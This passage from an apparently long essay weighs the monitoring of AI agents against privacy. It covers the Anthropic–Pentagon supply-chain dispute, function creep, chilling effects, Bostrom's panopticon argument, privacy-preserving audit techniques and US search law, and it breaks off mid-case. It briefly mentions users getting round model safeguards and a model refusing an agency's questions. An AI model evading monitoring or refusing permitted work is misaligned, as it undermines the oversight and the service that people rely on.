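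A monitor that reads everything can still misunderstand it. Its false positives can far outnumber its correct flags, and officials who have to prove a case in court must examine each flag. This limit protects people less if officials are looking for something embarrassing about a few known critics, because they can search for those names and ignore everyone else. A government that wants to intimidate people can also tolerate mistakes that a court would not.

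Another possible limit is that governments need someone to supply the AI, and the supplier may refuse. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models in all legal scenarios, while Anthropic ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. DW quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Hours earlier, according to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal.

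Both could be sincere, because the law permits some things that many people would call mass surveillance. American agencies can buy people's location data from commercial brokers, for example, and a contract that permits all legal uses could let them analyse it with AI. Amodei wanted Congress to set limits, according to the introduction to an interview in The Singju Post (2026).

The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations. A California court struck down one of them in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

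In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

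The government has a reasonable concern, since soldiers could die if a model refused to work during an operation. Arguably, elected officials, not a company, should also decide how the military uses its tools. But the dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the supplier can lose its government business and a competitor may accept the terms. The dispute is not evidence that the department was planning to spy on Americans. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its aims.

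### Function creep in earlier programmes

Function creep is the use of data or powers beyond the purposes for which they were granted. The US Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed investigators to search a home secretly and tell the occupant later. Politicians promoted the act as a response to terrorism, but this power covered any federal crime. Of 11,129 requests to use it in fiscal year 2013, 9,401 concerned drugs and 51 concerned terrorism, according to figures from the federal courts.

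In 2008, the council in Poole, England, used a law on investigatory powers to follow a family for about three weeks. Officials suspected the parents of lying about their address to get their child into a school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully. Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance and, with a few exceptions, limited it to more serious offences.

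Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its Covid-19 tracing system only to trace infections. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary law on criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. The case is a warning for anyone designing a store of agent logs. A general power to demand evidence can override a promise about a new database, even if the government passes no new law and does not intend to break its promise.

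These three well-known cases don't show how often function creep happens, because powers that stay within their limits rarely make the news. Lawmakers in Britain and Singapore also narrowed the powers once the public found out, and the Consolidated Audit Trail has become less intrusive over time.

Some extensions are also defensible. Many people would want the police to use a tracing record to catch a murderer. But a series of individually reasonable extensions could leave the translator with an agent whose records serve many purposes she never agreed to. The fourth premise seems right as a tendency, and the British case suggests that independent approval and publicity can limit that tendency.

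### Chilling effects after the Snowden disclosures

Surveillance can do harm even if officials never act on what they collect. People who believe that someone is watching them may avoid lawful activities, which researchers call a chilling effect. The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 gave researchers a way to look for this effect because public knowledge of surveillance changed at a known date.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", over 32 months. Views had been rising, but they dropped by nearly 30% after the 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance and then kept falling. Views of the less sensitive articles he used for comparison had no similar drop, so a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation. However, page views don't show why people stayed away,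 and interest in terrorism also depends on the news.

Other studies of behaviour found smaller effects. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by only a few per cent. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Sören Preibusch, 2015) found that people's interest in privacy rose briefly but their habits hardly changed.

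PEN America, an association of writers, surveyed more than 500 American writers in late 2013. In response to the disclosures about government surveillance, 28% said they had cut back on or avoided social media, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. Writers who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to answer, and respondents may have overstated their caution.

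An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on it. The reminder made people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. However, the study measured only what people said they would do.

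Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoid sensitive subjects when they know about surveillance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None tested AI agents. An agent's user has more to hide than someone who opens an encyclopedia, because she tells the agent what to do and why. If the translator thought officials could read the log, she might not tell her agent about her blood pressure, and it might then order a cold remedy that is dangerous for her.

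### Bostrom's argument for pervasive monitoring

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some technologies might justify even these harms. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from common materials.

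His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade.

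Ordinary policing would not be enough against a black ball that anyone could use. Suppose one person in a million would use it. A country of 50 million would then have 50 such people. If the police independently stop each of them with 99% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 40%. To reduce this to 5%, the police would have to stop each one with 99.9% probability. They could hardly do that if they only investigated people who were already under suspicion.

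Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer if somebody seems to be preparing a forbidden weapon. The system could blur intimate parts of the body and hide faces and names until investigators needed them.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. If it is true, the world has a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but the drawbacks could outweigh that reason. He recognises that a surveillance system could help a despot stay in power. He also considers building the capacity for intensive monitoring without switching it on, in case a black ball appears.

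Chan and colleagues connect this argument to agents by suggesting that agents as capable as human scientists might help groups without the necessary expertise develop biological or chemical weapons. This is a reason to watch for agents that order dangerous DNA, but a much weaker reason to read the log of one that prepares tax returns. The distinction will be less reassuring to someone who believes that any general-purpose agent could easily switch from one task to the other.

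One objection to pervasive monitoring is that it could replace one catastrophe with another. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan argued that new technology and a world government could remove some of the weaknesses that brought down earlier totalitarian regimes. He acknowledged that he was guessing, but put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Suppose that monitoring reduces the risk of devastation from 10% to 4% but creates a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls by only one percentage point, and nobody can estimate either risk that precisely.

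Another reply is that societies could prepare to withstand attacks. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes between preventing a disaster, stopping it from spreading and surviving it. If a pathogen has a 20% chance of escaping, and a 50% chance of spreading worldwide if it does, the risk of a worldwide outbreak is 10%. Faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air that halved the chance of spreading would reduce that risk as much as monitoring that halved the chance of escape. They would also work against natural diseases and wouldn't require anyone to read private messages.

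Resilience helps less against a weapon that destroys a city in a second. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest when attacks are easy, immediate and almost impossible to defend against. Nobody knows whether a technology that allows such attacks will appear. Even if it does, a government might build a cheaper panopticon without the blurring, and keep it after the danger has passed.

### Whether early oversight prevents worse surveillance

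Some supporters of moderate oversight argue that it could prevent harsh surveillance later. If agents helped a few people release a pathogen, and officials had no tested way to trace the agents, a frightened parliament might order the inspection of every computer. Congress's quick passage of the Patriot Act after the 2001 attacks lends this some support. The National Security Agency also began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks, and Congress did not end this until 2015. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

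The same history also supports the opposite conclusion. The United States already had large intelligence agencies in 2001, and the government gave them more power. In a crisis, a government would likely search any central store of agent logs that name people. This is a reason to start with measures that would be hard to turn against the public, such as duties to report incidents, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and records without names.

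### Strong monitoring, rejection and redesign

People can favour strong monitoring without trusting the state. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thinks that any serious plan to contain autonomous systems will rely on audits, logs and licences. As Leathern summarises his view, these risk becoming a dragnet. A supporter can accept that risk and still think that fraud victims, people rejected by a biased hiring agent and everyone exposed to a dangerous pathogen are worse off without monitoring, and that their losses also count as losses of freedom.

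Opponents of monitoring disagree about regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, wants proof of a specific market failure before governments intervene. The investor Marc Andreessen considers regulation a greater threat than the misuse of data. But many privacy campaigners want stricter rules for companies. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, argues that agents with near-total access to a person's digital life are incompatible with end-to-end encryption, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. The European digital rights group EDRi wants strict limits on the data that agents can reach. If agents never obtained the data, officials could not demand it from their deployers.

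Leathern believes that design can ease the conflict. He would give agents narrow, temporary permissions, keep their memory on the user's device and let regulators check proofs of compliance without seeing personal data. This could satisfy some people on both sides, but only if the techniques work for agents at scale and governments agree to use them. A government that wants to know what its critics are doing has no reason to choose a system that hides their activity.

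### Three agents and five questions

How much oversight is reasonable varies greatly between agents. The table applies the five questions about coverage, identification, purpose, authorisation and redress to three cases. The answers are suggestions for well-designed oversight, not descriptions of existing law.

| Question | Agent that trades futures | Agent that writes to its user's doctor | Government agent that selects tax audits |
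|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Traders above a set volume | Potentially every patient | The agency, and every taxpayer whose file the agent opens |
| Can officials identify people? | Yes, for large traders | No, unless the patient complains or a court orders it | The auditor can identify the responsible officials, and taxpayers only when a case requires it |
| What is the purpose? | To detect manipulation and excessive risk | To find product faults, such as wrong doses | To find errors, bias and misuse by officials |
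| Who authorises access? | The regulator for trading records, a court for private messages | The patient or a court | An auditor outside the agency |
| What redress exists? | A hearing before a penalty, and an appeal | A quick correction, and notice of who read the messages | An explanation, and a new decision by a person |

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Chan and colleagues note that the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, collects identifiable information about traders above a certain threshold so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. Suppose the limit on a position is 5,000 contracts, and a firm's five agents each hold 1,500 through different brokers. Each agent is within the limit, but the firm holds 7,500 contracts, which the regulator can discover only if it knows that the agents belong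 to the same firm. This monitoring is strict, but it covers few people and reveals little about their private lives.

A small mistake by the second agent could cause serious harm. If the translator's blood pressure is 160 and her agent writes 106, her doctor may stop a medicine she needs. Officials could look for such faults by testing the app with invented patients, and the app could ask her to confirm every number before sending it. Neither measure requires officials to read real messages. A rule that sent every message to a health regulator would probably catch more mistakes, but it would also expose the private lives of millions of people. Some of them might stop telling their doctors the truth.

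Detailed monitoring of the government's own agents can protect citizens from the state. Chan and colleagues compare the monitoring of agents to the ways citizens check on officials, including records of decisions, freedom of information requests and public reports. A tax agency could publish how many people its agent selects for audit and how often it is wrong, and let taxpayers see the entries about themselves. It should not publish the full log, which contains everyone's finances. If an official told the agent to audit the government's critics, the log might be the best evidence, so the official's own agency should not decide who may read it.

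## Techniques that check agents without exposing users

Several techniques can give a tax authority a count of faulty returns for each version of an app without revealing the underlying records. Companies already use some of them in commercial products, mostly to learn how people use software, but law enforcement requires more from these techniques.

### Detail and reach

Chan and colleagues compare ways of monitoring agents by how informative and how intrusive they are. Both depend largely on the detail of the data officials receive and the number of records they can reach. The data may be totals, records without names, or records with names. Officials may be able to reach all records, only those that match an approved query, or only those of a person they name in a request.

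| | All records | Records that match an approved query | A named person's records, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Number of returns each app filed | Number of returns with the home-office error, by app version | What one taxpayer's agent paid out in March |
| De-identified records | Every agent's log, without names | Logs of the sessions with the error, without names | Pointless, because the official knows whose log it is |
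| Identified records | Every log, with its user's name | Names and logs of all users whose agents paid a known fraudster | One suspect's log |

A surveillance state would want the kind of access described in the bottom left cell. The American audit trail for securities orders belongs in the cell above, though an agent's full log can identify its user even if it omits the user's name. For most product faults, a regulator could start with totals and ask for more detail only when a total looks wrong.

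### Differential privacy

Even a total can reveal what one person's agent did. Suppose an official asks a deployer how many users had an agent make a payment above €10,000 last month, and the answer is 1,340. He then asks the same question but excludes self-employed translators in one small town, and the answer is 1,339. If the town has only one such translator, he knows that her agent made a large payment.

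Differential privacy limits what a calculation reveals about any one record by adding random noise to the result. A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Many systems also allow the probability to exceed this limit by a tiny amount, δ.

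One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. The chance that this noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the error stays within about 6 in 95% of cases. The official might receive 1,337 instead of 1,340, which makes no difference to his work, but his two questions no longer expose the translator. If he previously thought there was a 10% chance that her agent had made a large payment, one noisy count could raise this to about 15% at most, even if he knew every other user's payments.

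Users still have to trust whoever holds the exact records and adds the noise. They wouldn't need that trust if each user's device added noise before sending anything, but the total would be much less accurate, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. If 100,000 devices each add noise of scale 2, the total is within about 1,750 of the true value in 95% of cases.

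The noise must also be larger if one user can change the answer by more than 1, as when the official counts payments instead of users.

| What the official counts | Most that one user can change the count | Noise scale at ε = 0.5 | Error in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a large payment | 1 | 2 | Up to about 6 |
| Large payments, at most 5 per user | 5 | 10 | Up to about 30 |
| Large payments, at most 100 per user | 100 | 200 | Up to about 600 |

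Without a limit per user, no finite amount of noise would be enough. A low limit keeps the noise small but undercounts the activity of the busiest users, who may be the ones a regulator most wants to know about.

Repeated questions weaken the protection because each answer contains fresh noise, which averaging removes. If the official asked his question 100 times and averaged the answers, the error would usually be below about half a user, so he would nearly always have the exact count. The ε values of the 100 answers add up to 50, which gives practically no protection. Designers therefore set a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε. With a budget of 1 per year, the authority could ask two questions at 0.5 each, or one question a week at about 0.02. The weekly answers would be off by up to about 156 in 95% of cases. An error that size hardly matters if 40,000 returns are faulty,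 but it makes the answers useless if only 30 are.

Differential privacy is designed to make results look almost the same with or without any one person's data. It can help officials find faults that affect many people, but it cannot help them identify an individual fraudster.

### Summaries of private conversations

A regulator may not know in advance what to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this problem. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. An analyst might see that many people ask for help with tax forms, but not who they are.

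Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented transcripts, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, summarising the 10 million daily sessions in the earlier hypothetical example would cost about $4,900 a day, though agent logs are often much longer than chats and would cost more to summarise.

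Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use its results. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations that spring without seeing any of them. The Stanford team found that more than half of its conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. Anthropic could not veto findings for being inconvenient, but it reviewed the data before releasing them. In each study, it removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups of conversations, mainly where a description revealed how users had got round its safeguards.

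The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. It also showed that questions need careful wording, because nobody can read the conversations to check whether the model has misunderstood them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. The company dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. A regulator that asked "Which rule did this agent break?" could get reports of violations by agents that had followed the rules.

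Anthropic also paid privacy specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, although they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that it can still leak private facts about a person despite its layers of protection. They also argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Kairouz works at Google, which has developed a rival method, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on instructing a model to leave out private details.

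*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the rival method, uses differential privacy to group conversations and count their keywords. A model picks at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, the software adds noise to the counts, and another model writes each summary from the most common keywords alone. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions.

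This protection removes much of the detail from the summaries. Liu and colleagues found that 72% of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones at the weakest privacy setting, but only 8% did at the strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting was fairly loose, because its values of ε add up to about 5. That allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of nearly 150, compared with 1.65 at ε = 0.5. An AI judge chose the private summaries over the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it gave both kinds average scores below 1.4 out of 5 for how well they described the conversations.

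Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If ε is 0.5 per conversation and the translator has 20 conversations, the guarantee for all 20 together weakens to ε = 10. A regulator of agents would need a guarantee for each user, because one agent may produce hundreds of log entries a day.

Google has nevertheless put Urania to use. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, for which people often upload family pictures. *SHIP* (2026), which compares methods of this kind, points out that earlier work mostly reports each attribute separately. The tax authority needs to know which app version makes which error, so separate lists of common errors and common versions would not be enough.

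### Secure hardware with attestation

Differential privacy limits what the results reveal, but someone still has to hold the raw data. Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that the computer's owner cannot read. They can also show outsiders which program is running, a process called attestation. Cheu and colleagues describe a system at Google that combines such hardware with differential privacy. They designed it on the assumption that the company running it might try to spy on users.

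A tax authority could adapt the design as follows.

1. The authority writes a program that counts faulty returns by app version and adds noise. It publishes the code and the value of ε, and enters both in a public log that nobody can quietly change.
2. The software that holds a user's records checks the public log. It then encrypts the records and attaches a rule that only this program may read them.
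3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, checks the attestation. It gives the decryption key only to the program that the rule names.
4. The program reads the records inside the sealed memory, and only the noisy totals come out.

Google's key service also tracks the privacy budget. It stores the budget with the keys, so an operator who wiped the budget to ask more questions would also destroy the keys to the data. The sealed program can include an AI model. In one use, a small model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and the software resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next.

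Users no longer have to trust the operator with their data, but they must trust the chip maker. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and do not collude. That is reasonable for a company but less so for a government that could pressure both. The system also does not yet protect against side channels, indirect clues such as how long a program runs or how large an encrypted file is. Outsiders cannot verify that old data are deleted on time. If a deployer supplies false logs, the hardware will keep them private and add them up correctly, but the total will still be wrong.

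*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now also uses secure hardware to train the models behind its Android keyboard. Compared with the previous system, training is faster, the models are more accurate, and the privacy guarantees are stronger and can be verified by outsiders. This is good evidence that the approach works at a large scale, but weaker evidence that it would work for law enforcement, because keyboard users, unlike people trying to evade the law, have little reason to falsify the data they provide.

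### Two trials with outside examiners

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, builds tools that let outsiders examine a company's systems without seeing the private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of these tools. In both, an outsider proposed a calculation, the company approved it, and the outsider received only the result.

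The first trial, in 2023, tested whether Dailymotion, a French video platform, promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. The company put data about its videos and how often it recommended them on a secure server, and gave researchers made-up data for developing their code. Dailymotion then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion. The arrangement avoided a lengthy legal review, but the researchers had to trust Dailymotion to supply the right data.

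In the second trial, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wanted to test an Anthropic model with biology questions without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights secret. OpenMined put the questions and the model into secure hardware, which certified that only code approved by both sides had run. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

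The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and both the model and the questions were already public. It therefore tested the procedure but not its performance on a modern model. Beers and Toner say that using the procedure on a modern model would require significant engineering work, but they still conclude that AI companies can no longer use privacy and trade secrets as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Their conclusion seems right for analyses of existing records, like Dailymotion's, but premature for the largest models.

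The company could also reject any question in both trials. A deployer whose agents leave income off tax returns would have a reason to reject a question about missing income. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research. They also want future versions to detect owners who delete records or swap the audited model for another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

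Sometimes an official or a bank needs only a yes or a no. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, one red and one green, and a friend wants to prove to him that their colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

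Software can use digital signatures to prove one fact without revealing others. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) gives the example of a driver's licence. Someone who shows a licence to prove her age also reveals everything else on the card, while a digital proof could confirm only that she is old enough. Similarly, an agent could prove to a shop that a recognised issuer has signed its credential, without showing an identifier that the shop could match with a pharmacy's records.

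Such a proof could also enforce the translator's €500 daily cap across two banks that do not share their records. Each bank signs a sealed version of the total the agent has paid out there that day, which fixes the number without revealing it. Before the agent makes a €200 payment at the first bank, it proves that the two sealed totals plus €200 come to no more than €500. The first bank learns that the payment is within the cap, but it can also learn a little about the agent's spending at the other bank. If the agent has already spent €100 at the first bank, for example, that bank can work out that the agent has spent at most €200 at the other.

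The banks have to trust the mathematics, the software and each other's signatures. They must also check that the totals are current, or the agent could use an old total to hide later payments. The proof covers only the payments in the totals, so it would miss spending from an undisclosed third account, just as a hash chain misses a payment that the software never logged.

### Split custody

A regulator that will sometimes need to open a full log can divide the key so that nobody can open the log alone. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the deployer, a court and the data protection authority each hold a share. The software picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The deployer gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 11. The court gets the height at x = 2 (15), and the data protection authority gets the height at x = 3 (19). Any two of them can combine their shares to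 draw the line and read the key at x = 0. One share alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through a single point can have any slope and so cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

Any two of the three can open the log, so it remains accessible if one loses its share of the key. But any two can also collude, and a government that controls both the court and the data protection authority can open the log without the third. Split custody also achieves little if the deployer keeps an unencrypted copy of the log, because the police could demand that copy directly.

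The same idea lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing their own data to one another. Suppose three companies use the same hiring agent, and a regulator wants to know how many applicants over 50 it has rejected in total. A company with 120 such rejections splits that number into random parts that add up to it, such as 45, −310 and 385, and sends one part to each of three independent bodies. The other companies do the same. Each body publishes the sum of the parts it receives, and the three sums add up to the total. The bodies can learn a company's figure only if all three pool their parts.

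More complicated calculations are slower. This method, called secure multi-party computation, requires many messages between the parties, according to Trask and colleagues. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate directly with encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Even so, practical use has begun. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly.

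### Does structured transparency ease the trade-off?

Trask and colleagues call the aim of all these techniques structured transparency. A system achieves it to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a sniffer dog can indicate that a suitcase contains no explosives without revealing what else is in it.

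They divide the task into five parts. For the count of faulty tax returns, these would be:

- input privacy: whoever does the counting cannot read the returns;
- output privacy: nobody can work out an individual return from the result;
- input verification: the returns are genuine;
- output verification: the agreed calculation is the one that ran;
- flow governance: nobody can change these arrangements without the consent of those entitled to a say.

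Trask and colleagues argue that the conflict between using information and protecting it is less fundamental than it often appears. They trace much of it to three problems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of data can reuse it. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes with others, like the age and address on a licence. The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer with access to everything needs an overseer of its own.

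Trask and colleagues' claim is most convincing for bundling. The tax authority can find the faulty version of an app without collecting anyone's clinic bills, so it gains information while users lose almost no privacy. Secure hardware also helps with recursive oversight, since even a small organisation could check which program had read the logs without reading them itself. But Trask and colleagues accept that nobody can fully solve the copy problem. For example, an official can photograph the screen once a court and a deployer have opened the translator's log.

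Differential privacy still involves a trade-off between privacy and detail, set by a number that somebody has to choose. Urania's loss of topics shows how much information can disappear as a result. Better methods may reduce that loss, but they could not reveal a rare event while hiding the person involved. The techniques therefore ease the conflict between oversight and privacy most for precise questions about many people, and least for open-ended investigations of a few.

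### Vague rules, chosen questions and names

A proof needs an exact statement, so it works for a €500 cap but not for a duty to act in the user's interests. A deployer could have a model read its agent's log and score the agent's loyalty, then prove that the score was 0.9 without revealing the log. This would prove only that the model gave that score. Somebody would still have to read the log to judge whether the agent had been loyal.

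Somebody also has to choose the questions. Secure hardware would run a program that counts tax errors, but it would just as reliably run one that lists everyone whose agent booked a train to a demonstration. Requiring every result to be differentially private would block the list, but not a count for each district. Tamkin and colleagues warn that totals can reveal sensitive information about a community without exposing any individual. For example, a noisy count of agents that order religious books could show the police which neighbourhood to watch. Publishing the approved programs would at least let outsiders object to them, provided the government kept none secret.

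At some point, the authority also needs names. Suppose the noisy counts show that one version of the translator's app made the home-office mistake in about 38,000 returns. The authority can order the deployer to fix the app and warn its users without learning their names, but it cannot collect the unpaid tax or prosecute a fraudster without knowing who they are. A private design can delay identification and limit it to people whose cases require it, but who may authorise it is a legal question.

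Finally, a government may prefer a less private design. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and ask for whom a flow of information is ideal. Anthropic, for example, runs Clio in two ways. For research, the tool hides small groups and individual accounts. For safety work, the company turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This helped it catch a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules. Anthropic had a legitimate reason and disclosed the practice, but a government with the same tool could turn off the same protections to look for its critics.

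## Legal limits on access to agent records

A well-designed system can keep the translator's name sealed until somebody authorises its release. The law determines who can authorise the release, what they must show first, and whether the deployer must hold the records at all.

### Duties to report, to keep records and to search

A legislature that wants deployers to help catch people who use agents for fraud could require them to report any fraud they happen to discover, to keep every user's log for a year in case investigators ask for it, or to search the logs for signs of fraud. Unlike a duty to report, which mainly affects people whose conduct has already attracted attention, a duty to search affects every user.

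American courts treat a duty to report differently from a duty to search because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not stop a company from searching its own records for its own reasons and giving what it finds to the police. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) describes how the distinction between government and private searches supports 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, the federal law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report such material when they detect it, but they do not have to look for it. Appeals courts have rejected defendants' argument that the law makes companies search on the government's behalf. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit explained that companies remain free not to search their users' data.

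A legal duty to search logs would be much harder to defend. If the law made the deployer scan every log for tax fraud, a court could treat the scan as a government search of people whom nobody suspects. Prosecutors might then be unable to use the evidence, and fraudsters could escape convictions that a voluntary scan would have supported. A rule that the deployer must refuse payments above €500 is easier to defend, because the software can enforce it without reporting anything to officials.

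The main precedent on record-keeping is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Act required banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. According to De Mello Barreto, the Court upheld it partly because it gave officials no direct access without legal process, it covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. A duty to record large payments by agents would fit that reasoning, but a duty to keep everything the translator tells her agent would fit it badly, since most of what she says has nothing to do with crime.

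A duty only to report has a different weakness, since it rewards firms for not looking. Suppose two deployers each have 200 fraudsters among their users. One scans its logs, reports the 150 it finds and has to explain why it missed the other 50. The other never scans and has nothing to report. De Mello Barreto compares this with Meta, which reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook pages but cannot read WhatsApp messages because it encrypts them by default. Deployers could make monitoring similarly difficult by running models on users' devices.

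That would also protect the translator's privacy, so a legislature should not assume that a firm without access to its users' records is evading the law. A firm that holds readable logs and never checks them has less excuse. Lawmakers could require deployers to publish what share of activity they check, which would expose firms that check nothing without requiring any firm to read more. The problem is also smaller when a company must report its own accidents, because a victim such as Hugging Face may notice the intrusion and announce it first.

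### From bank slips to phone locations

Compulsory agent records are more worrying because American officials have often not needed a warrant to read records held by companies. Under the third-party doctrine, someone who voluntarily gives information to a company can no longer reasonably expect to keep it from the government. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If it covered agents' logs, the Constitution would not require a warrant to read the instructions people give their agents.

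Courts later began to narrow the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to provide data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google produced data without names for 19 users, then a longer record of the movements of nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

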